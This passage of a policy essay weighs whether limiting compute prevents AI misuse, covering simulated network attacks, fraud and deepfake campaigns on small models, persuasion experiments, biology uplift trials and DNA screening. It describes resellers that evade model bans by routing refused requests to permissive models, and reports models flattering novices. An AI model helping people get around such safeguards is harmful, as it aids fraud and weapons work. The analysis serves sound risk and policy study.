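If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every n. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, may be an example. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete it, but the newer version succeeded in three attempts out of ten. It is hard to say whether the first version would have succeeded with more attempts. Ten failures in a row do not show that a model's chance of success is zero, because a model with a 26 per cent chance on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. Attackers who keep trying will therefore waste some money on hopeless attempts. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget for each attempt grows, this cost first falls, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already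 gone wrong.

The figure of 22 attempts is too low for most real attacks because the attempts aren't independent. The model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the target stays the same. Suppose one company in ten has a weakness that the model can always exploit, and the other nine have none. The model's average success rate is still 10 per cent, but 22 attempts against one randomly chosen company are no more likely to succeed than one. In a less extreme case, where the model has a 20 per cent chance per attempt against half of all companies and no chance against the rest, 22 attempts against a randomly chosen company have about a 50 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

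McFadyen and colleagues tested how much fresh starts help by comparing one long attempt with ten separate attempts that shared the same total number of tokens. They counted the ten as a success if any one of them worked. On tasks where the models used tools, splitting the tokens raised the success rate only slightly, from 67 to 70 per cent for software repairs, from 66 to 72 for command-line tasks, and from about 63 to 65 for mathematics. The gain was smaller for newer models, and a few of them did worse with ten short attempts. Each of the ten attempts had only a tenth of the tokens, so the results are weaker evidence about someone who can pay for ten full-length attempts. The experiment also did not include the hacking tests. But it does suggest that on long technical tasks it is better to let a good model keep working than to restart it repeatedly.

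Independence is a much better assumption when the attacker doesn't care whom he hits. In the example where one company in ten is vulnerable, 22 attempts on 22 different companies again give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. This works for an extortion gang that will take any victim, but not for a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry.

Failed attempts against a real network can also alert defenders, but AISI's simulation has none. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and each failure has a 20 per cent chance of alerting a defender who permanently shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36 per cent, even if he can pay for a million attempts. The simulation also begins after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network. AISI acknowledges that its results do not show how models perform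 against defended company systems. That is a good reason to doubt that $1,000 is enough to break into a well-run bank. But the obstacle there is the bank's security, so this does not support premise 4.

### Harms that grow with the number of copies

The premise is strongest where the harm depends on how many copies of a model can run at once. The table uses the same assumptions as before: 10^11 operations per token, and H100s that run at 40 per cent of their top speed and rent for $3.92 an hour.

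| Job | Tokens | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full attempt at a network attack | 100 million | 7 | $27 |
| 22 attempts | 2.2 billion | 150 | $600 |
| 10,000 attempts | 1 trillion | 69,000 | $270,000 |
| One day's surveillance of 100 million people, 10,000 tokens each | 1 trillion | 69,000 | $270,000 |
| The same, 1 million tokens each | 100 trillion | 6.9 million | $27 million |

These estimates are rough. Chips often run well below 40 per cent of their top speed when a model generates text, because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. But a server can store and reuse its work on text the model has already read, which saves a lot of compute in long attacks. The first row is fairly close to the $46 that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

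A group with a single eight-chip server would need almost a year to make 10,000 attempts. A developer with 100,000 H100s could make them all in about 42 minutes. This is the best argument that stolen or downloaded weights are less useful than they seem, because the group gets the same model as the developer but can run only one copy for every 12,500 the developer can run. The difference matters if the aim is to hit thousands of organisations on the same day, before any of them can warn the others. It matters much less to extortionists, who could still make about 27 attempts a day and might struggle to negotiate with that many victims. A richer group could rent more servers, but it would need 360 to finish in a day, and an order that large is harder to place without being noticed.

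Mass surveillance is the clearest case for premise 4, though it depends on how much the government wants to watch. Reading 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words) a day for each of 100 million people would take about 2,900 H100s running around the clock. Export controls are unlikely to keep a determined state from getting that many. At a million tokens per person per day, which might cover recorded speech and some video, it would take 290,000 chips, about a seventh of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. The government could use fewer chips by having a small model read everything and pass only the suspicious parts to a large one. A shortage of chips therefore makes surveillance less thorough but may not prevent it.

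Large-scale automated research, for instance on weapons, also depends on the number of copies. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips can run a tenth as many artificial researchers. It could pursue fewer projects at a time, but each might go just as fast, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones and, if McFadyen and colleagues' results carry over, ten copies working separately on one hard technical problem add little to one copy that keeps going. Drone swarms are a weaker example, because the number of drones would probably be a tighter limit than compute. Each drone that steers itself needs a chip on board, so the compute needed grows with the swarm, but the chip has to be small and light and could well be an ordinary consumer product, which US controls exempt.

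Toby Ord's GovAI report on inference scaling explains why this limit might tighten. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If developers improve their models mainly by having them use 100 times as much compute on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stolen weights are then worth less, since most of the money in large-scale use goes on running the model. Ord seems to have become a little more cautious about this. His first version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said that inference scaling would lower the importance of open-weight models, but eight months later he wrote that it would "somewhat lower" it.

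Ord also points out that the same trend helps someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. They can use a lot of compute per question on a weaker model, and perhaps get answers that would otherwise have required a larger training run. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold smaller training run takes about 25 times as much inference compute. At that rate, an attempt that costs $46 would cost $1,150 with a model trained on a tenth of the compute, and $29,000 with one trained on a hundredth. A terrorist group could plausibly afford one attempt at either price, but is unlikely to be able to afford ten thousand.

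Using more tokens can make up for a weaker model only up to a point. MIRI finds that performance stops rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and that larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks. A weaker model may therefore never reach the required level, however many tokens it uses. Ord also says that getting past such plateaus takes substantial research and engineering, which few small groups could do themselves.

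Lennart Heim agreed with his interviewers in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that inference scaling strengthens the case for export controls. Ord expects such controls to become less effective, because inference does not need one huge data centre and many more companies can supply the chips. The two views are compatible, because controls on chip sales can limit a state that wants to run millions of copies of a model but not a group that rents enough chips to run a few dozen.

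The price of using a model is also falling. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that token prices had dropped almost 60 per cent since May, even though chip rents had risen, according to the Chinese technology site IThome. This makes a private server worse value relative to a paid service, whose provider might notice what the customer is doing. If prices fell because software now gets more tokens out of each chip, a group with one server can also attempt more attacks in a day. The developer with 100,000 chips gains by the same factor, so it still has 12,500 times the group's capacity.

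## What weak and cheap systems can already do

Renting a gaming card around the clock costs about $350 a month, and one card can run a model with 30 billion parameters. Premise 5 is that the systems within a small actor's reach, including models of this size, cannot do harm comparable to the worst harm a frontier model could do. Small models can already do much of the work involved in fraud, blackmail and propaganda. But almost all the evidence concerns these common crimes, not attacks that kill many people.

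### How small a capable model can be

Puri, the RAND researcher who disputes premise 5, counts a model as low-compute if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. He downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face ranking and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, he found the size that a quarter of the models above a given score fell below. For a score of 35 per cent, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. Meta's large and small Llama models converged on about 45 per cent, not far below the ranking's highest score of 52 per cent.

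Puri admits that developers may have tuned their models to these tests, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is useful. He does not mention that the size he tracks would fall if many people uploaded slightly altered copies of small models, even if the smallest capable model were no smaller. The data are also old. His paper is from January 2026, but the newest Llama models in it, version 3.3, came out in December 2024. The exact rate is therefore doubtful, but small models have probably improved since he collected his data, so the old data make him more likely to understate what they can do now.

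### Four campaigns on old chips

Puri started from real cases to find out how much compute a criminal needs, so he could not choose a scale that suited his argument.

| Campaign | Real case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (emails that impersonate someone the victim trusts) | Ubiquiti, a network-equipment company, lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
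| Disinformation | 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 messages about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images | DeepNude, a 2019 program that "undressed" people in photographs | About 100,000 images |
| Voice cloning | Phone fraud in the voice of a relative or friend | A live conversation, with each reply ready in one or two seconds |

He split each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or turning speech into text, and measured the compute each task took on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip introduced in 2017. He then repeated the calculation many times, varying the size of the model, the length of the texts and the time available. Finally, he multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as researching the victims, and divided the lower estimates by ten in case better software saves compute.

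One V100 or one Apple desktop chip had enough capacity for much of the estimated range for each campaign, and US export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s together exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri says such a system would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

A rough calculation supports him. The largest version of the disinformation campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. AISI allows ten times as many, 100 million, for a single attempt at its simulated network attack. Spread over 15 days, the campaign needs fewer than eight tokens a second. Generating all the posts with a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, which one H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed can do in 25 minutes.

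Puri is therefore almost certainly right that compute would not stop these campaigns. He is less sure that models this small are good enough to carry them out, which he says nobody has fully proven. Some of their output is convincing, since people in experiments he cites recognised fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. They did about as well with synthetic voices, some of which came from a model with fewer than 10 million parameters. His evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a much larger model. He assumes that small open models can match it because users have since rated some of them higher in general conversation.

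The harm done by past campaigns is also hard to measure. Puri says that people think the Brexit accounts, which posted 65,000 messages, influenced the referendum's outcome, but he does not estimate how many votes or opinions they changed. He writes that voice-cloning fraud affected about 25 per cent of Americans, but that figure comes from a survey by the security company McAfee and includes people who only know someone who had experienced such a scam.

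The thieves in the Ubiquiti case took $46 million in 2015, before language models could write a convincing email, so the crime did not require AI. A cheap model would mainly have saved them labour. Puri's simulation assumes that the attackers already control company email accounts, and getting those may be harder than writing the messages.

### Why a lower threshold would not help

If the attacks take so little compute, a government might try to restrict much smaller amounts. Puri argues that this would also stop ordinary work. He estimated the compute for five common business and academic jobs and concluded that each needs more than any of the attacks, but this is false for two of them. The table compares his estimates with totals for the two text campaigns, calculated from his ranges at two operations per parameter per token.

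| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day's email at a company of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Phishing campaign | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 |
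| Training a program that recommends products or adverts | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Part of the discrepancy seems to come from an arithmetic error. Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email and gets 800,000 tokens, but the product is 10 million. Correcting this raises the estimate for email screening to about 10^16 operations, which only reaches the bottom of the range for the disinformation campaign.

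His conclusion about policy still holds, because it only requires the ranges to overlap. A limit low enough to stop the smaller phishing campaigns would also stop a few hours of automated driving and a routine biology experiment. It would also be almost impossible to enforce, since enforcement would mean monitoring what people do with gaming cards at home. Existing legal thresholds don't cover this use, because they count the compute spent on training a model.

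Puri considers the objection that restricting compute at least stops attackers from expanding their campaigns. He accepts this for drone swarms and mass surveillance, but replies that a small campaign can have a large effect, again citing Brexit. His reply is weak for propaganda without better evidence about the Brexit campaign, but it is stronger for phishing, because one successful email can cost a company millions.

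He would rather have regulators test directly whether a model can deceive or persuade people. He admits that such tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could deliberately make a model do badly on them. Filters on what a model writes have a similar difficulty, because a script for phone fraud may look much like one for an honest sales call.

### Whether larger models persuade better

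The case against premise 5 is stronger if small models can change people's minds about as well as large ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write short messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages in a survey of 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, two of the best closed models of the time. The larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and keeping to the assigned position. The best models already did both every time, so making them larger could not improve this further.

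In the 2024 version of this research, no model was significantly more persuasive than the messages written by humans, though Puri cites the published version as evidence that small models are more persuasive than people. Across all the models, persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by almost five points. Qwen did better than this trend would predict, which shows that a good small model can compete with larger ones, but it doesn't show that size makes no difference.

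In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed politics with one of 19 models. Talking to GPT-4o changed their opinions 41 per cent more than reading a message it had written. Ten times as much training compute made a model only 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

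The same team also raised the persuasiveness of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They had the small model write at least 12 possible replies each time and used a second model to choose the one most likely to change the person's mind.

A small group would struggle to copy this exactly, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o specially trained on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured how people's opinions changed.

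Newer systems can be more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with laypeople, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions, who could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and still won by 4.1 after the debaters had practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

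The experiment compared AI with people and included no small models, so it does not contradict the earlier results on size. The frontier models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A small model can also write a lot quickly, and its factual errors might not make it much less persuasive, so it may have a good part of the same advantage. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at adjusting how persuasively it wrote when instructed to.

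Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend arguing about politics with a stranger's chatbot. These are good reasons to doubt that a propagandist could swing an election this way. They are less reassuring about fraud, because a victim needs to believe the story only until the money is gone. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as the professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, though persuading someone to hand over their savings is much harder.

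### Fraud and sexual-image abuse

The FBI published figures on AI-related offences for the first time in its report on crime in 2025. The figures appear in its announcement, which Alaska Native News reprinted as *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. These made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion in total losses. AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

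Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Romance scams accounted for more than $19 million, and calls using cloned voices of relatives for more than $5 million. The FBI said the true figures might be higher. iTnews infers from AI's small share of investment fraud that most victims don't recognise when AI is used, but the share would also be small if most of these frauds didn't use AI.

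The figures for business email fraud, the crime in the Ubiquiti case, are a reason for caution. Puri reports that companies lost $2.9 billion to it in 2023 and that the FBI named generative AI as a key driver. IC3 puts the 2025 losses at $3 billion, hardly more, although AI had become much better and cheaper. The FBI connected only a little over $30 million of that, about 1 per cent, to AI. Even if the true share is ten times as high, most of this fraud doesn't depend on AI.

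Fraud statistics also don't separate small models from large ones. A fraudster may be running an open model at home or paying for a chatbot subscription, and can get either. The biggest criminal groups may not need AI for labour. Gangs in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency investment fraud that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and they force victims of human trafficking to do the work. AI could let these gangs contact more people, and let smaller groups run the same long deceptions without a large staff.

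Sexual-image abuse is a clearer case of serious harm from a small model. DeepNude was a variant of pix2pix, an image program light enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week in 2019, and copies kept circulating after the original was taken offline. Blackmailers use such programs to make nude images of real people and threaten to publish them. Puri connects this to the "global sextortion crisis" that the FBI declared in 2023, but blackmailers also use real photographs, so the FBI's declaration does not measure how much of the problem comes from AI.

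Financial loss is a poor measure of the harm from sexual blackmail, because a victim who pays $500, or nothing, may still suffer for years. Extortion, a much broader category that includes sexual blackmail, was one of the three most common complaints to the FBI in 2025, but it was not among the ten crimes with the largest losses.

Hundreds of millions of dollars in losses and tens of thousands of victims a year are a serious social problem, and limits on compute will do very little to reduce it. But the harm is spread across many separate incidents, so police, banks and potential victims can learn from the early ones. A mass-casualty attack may leave no chance to learn, and premise 5 could still be true if it refers only to catastrophes of that kind.

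### Small models in biology

Biology is the hard case for that narrower claim, because specialised models there need far less compute than general ones. Puri writes that someone using AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little compute, but he does not simulate such a case. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is at least 660 times as many. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which a small company or a well-funded group could afford.

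*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) considers compute thresholds impractical for biological tools. Developers could evade a lower threshold set specifically for these tools, because regulators often define a biological model by the share of biological data in its training, and developers can change that share.

A model that is cheap to train is not necessarily dangerous, however. AlphaFold, for example, is useful throughout medicine. Evaluators have said more about general models than specialised ones. In 2024, OpenAI concluded that o1, its first reasoning model, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still rated the risk as limited, because the model gave experts no new knowledge and could not replace the laboratory skills that non-experts lack. That judgement is two years old and concerns a large general model, so it is little help in assessing a small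 specialised one.

Evaluators don't yet have an agreed standard for specialised models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that developers and policymakers have not set clear and consistent boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risks. Some developers take their own precautions. For example, the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Another developer with the same amount of compute could include them.

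Specialised biological models are cheap to train, so a shortage of compute won't reliably stop a small group from obtaining one. The group may still be unable to cause mass casualties with it, because that also depends on how much the model adds to what its members already know and can do in a laboratory.

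## What an attacker needs besides compute

There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, according to Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University cited in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Nearly all of that history came before AI models could help an attacker, so a shortage of compute can't explain why attacks have been so rare. Other obstacles must have stopped people, and if they still do, restricting compute may add little protection for now.

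### The other inputs

A serious attack takes intent, skill, materials, equipment, money, time and secrecy. AI can replace some of these far better than others.

| Input | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|
| Intent | Almost nothing |
| Skill | Knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, but not practised hands |
| Materials | Help with finding suppliers, but not the goods themselves |
| Equipment | Advice on choosing and using it |
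| Money | Some, through fraud |
| Time | Faster planning, analysis and paperwork, while living things grow no faster |
| Secrecy | Fewer accomplices, but the developer of a closed model can see the requests |

Of the things an attacker needs besides compute, intent is probably the scarcest. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that terrorism is so rare because most people don't want to commit it. The few who do are rarely trained biologists.

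Dario Amodei worries that AI will remove this protection, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. Amodei is describing what happens when someone with the motive no longer needs years of training, so Manheim's point about the past doesn't refute him.

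Amodei's argument works only if skill is the input that malicious people lack. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that this is true in biology, because even a non-state group can afford a laboratory, and the main obstacle is knowing what to do in it. Cyberattacks need even fewer physical inputs. But a group with money could try to recruit scientists instead of waiting for AI, as one group has done.

### Aum Shinrikyo

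Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse its leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted. Much of what outsiders know about its biological weapons programme comes from interviews with former leading members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) uses these interviews to study how terrorists develop such weapons. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

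Few terrorist groups have had resources or expertise comparable to the cult's. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician.

In 1990 and 1993, the cult attacked with what it believed were biological weapons. Its targets included Japan's parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody, and the authorities did not notice the first ones. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

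Aum Shinrikyo's chemists had more success than its biologists. In March 1995, members of the group released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. Transformer reports 14 deaths and estimates that a better-planned release could have killed hundreds, or possibly thousands.

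The biological programme mainly lacked hands-on skill, rather than money or education. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, as saying that such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas he thought a properly trained chemist could follow a recipe. The cult's virologist had the wrong kind of practice, and a doctorate evidently did not make up for it.

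Bad management also did a lot to hold the cult back. Priorities shifted with Asahara's whims, and members spent time on earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. The cult went ahead with attacks even though its own tests had given no sign that the product worked. An AI adviser might have pointed out many of these mistakes, but that would have helped only if the cult had taken its advice.

Secrecy also hindered the cult. It apparently decided against ordering biological material from a legitimate collection because investigators might trace the purchase. It used less reliable sources instead and probably never obtained a dangerous strain. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. It did not seriously resume biological work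 until 1992. In 1993 police took samples after neighbours complained about a smell from a cult building, but nobody tested the samples until after the underground attack.

Bleek thinks that each of several obstacles would have been enough to defeat the cult's biological programme. This is somewhat reassuring, because AI might remove only one or two of them. But he warns against generalising from such a strange group. Much of its failure came from bungling, and a later group may be more competent. The cult also kept trying for years despite repeated failures, so a good AI adviser would have had a long time to help it.

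### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could give beginners the laboratory skill that Aum lacked. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

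The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a real laboratory in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The judges did not know who had used AI.

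The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

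Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI.

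The researchers then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given that interval, AI may have had no effect or reduced the chance of success. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 per cent by 2.35 gives a little under 16 per cent, so most beginners would still have failed.

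The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Expert-sounding advice may have been of limited help partly because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching somebody do it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. In one task the models also often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task, so the limited benefit wasn't simply due to participants ignoring it.

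More than half of the people without AI managed the cell task, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. So practical skill may be a weaker barrier than Aum's failure suggests, at least for some steps.

The trial measured only the contribution of skill, because Hong and colleagues supplied almost everything else. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to hide, and could do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A real attacker would have a harder time on all three counts, but might work for years instead of eight weeks, or find a better-trained partner.

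### Newer models and skilled users

The trial used models that are now out of date, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. No trial on this scale with models from 2026 seems to have appeared.

Higher test scores are a poor substitute for such a trial because they indicate little about what a beginner can do with a model. In spring 2025, o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Hong's participants had access to o3, but nearly all failed to complete the core tasks.

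A trained biologist is better able than a novice to spot a model's wrong answers and use its right ones. Google and Anthropic have asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models. Transformer reports that the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity specialists it interviewed worried more about skilled people than about beginners. Hong's trial included no experienced laboratory biologists, so it can't settle which group is the greater concern.

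Developers have become less confident that their models could not meaningfully help an attacker. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, which can assist with many complex scientific tasks. It therefore treats them as potentially useful to a well-resourced group unless safeguards prevent this, but it has not published a measurement of how useful they are.

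Not every new model seems to be a large advance. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, found that OpenAI's latest flagship model was highly capable in biology, but that changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct step up.

Specialised biological tools are cheap to train, but a user currently needs considerable expertise to give them the right inputs and understand the output. RAND suggests that AI agents with access to these tools may lower this barrier for malicious users.

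The best evidence of how skilled people use these models comes from five cases in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic banned their accounts, in at least two cases for using Claude from regions it does not serve. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu that might have increased the virus's pandemic potential. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a customer of an illicit reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour.

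The people involved were working scientists, mostly in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. It interprets the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, and says the cases do not show that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent. The scientists already had training, laboratories and funding. Claude mainly saved them time, and none of them needed any chips.

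Blocking their access to Claude didn't necessarily cut them off from AI either. One reseller automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them, and it regained access to Claude within days of a ban. SecureBio argues in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that strong safeguards on a few closed models achieve little if capable open-weight models lack them. One such model is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models on those tasks, but as with o3, doing well on them doesn't necessarily mean the model would enable somebody to carry out the work.

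AI replaces missing skill most directly when the work is done on a computer. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group already had hardware and knew how to work with it. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

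### When compute would start to matter

How much a restriction achieves depends on which input is scarce. Take a group that already wants to attack. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of having the necessary skill, a 40 per cent chance of getting the materials and equipment, and a 50 per cent chance of avoiding detection for long enough. If these are independent, its chance of success is

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01

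or 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the inputs aren't really independent, since Aum's fear of detection also made it harder for the cult to get materials. But the sum shows how the value of a restriction can change.

If AI adds nothing to the group's skill, the group's overall chance stays at 1 per cent whether or not it has access to AI. If a better model raised the chance of sufficient skill to 50 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 10 per cent, and keeping that model away from the group would prevent nine-tenths of the risk. A restriction that made no difference with earlier models could therefore become very valuable as models improve.

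Hong's trial suggests that for beginners using mid-2025 models, the situation was much closer to the first case. For skilled people and current models, nobody outside the developers has good evidence, and the developers say they are unsure.

Even in the second case, however, restricting compute is useful only as an indirect way to restrict the model. Advice takes few tokens, so a shortage of chips would not stop the group from using a model it could access. Limits on training compute help only by delaying the release of open weights for a model with the dangerous skill. In hacking, open-weight models lag behind closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If the lag in biology is similar, governments would have about that long between the first closed model that supplies the missing skill and the first that anyone can download. After that, the remaining barriers would be materials, equipment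 and secrecy.

A control on materials doesn't have this weakness. If it halves the group's chance of getting the materials it needs, it halves the overall risk, whether or not the group has AI. The chance of a successful attack falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent without a helpful model, and from 10 per cent to 5 per cent with one, so the control prevents ten times as many successful attacks when AI supplies the skill. It would work equally well if the attacker had learned the skill at university.

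### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA for vaccines and much basic research. In 2017 scientists used about $100,000 worth of it to build horsepox, a virus that is harmless to people but related to smallpox. They had no bad intentions, but the result alarmed biosecurity experts. DNA suppliers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and, if something matches, check who the customer is and what the work is for.

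Screening DNA orders can work against small actors, whom chip controls hardly affect. A small group can rent a few dozen chips, and the cloud company cannot easily tell what those chips are computing. A DNA company has to know the sequence to make it, so it can recognise a dangerous order of any size. Screening causes honest customers little trouble, because the company has to question only those whose orders raise a concern.

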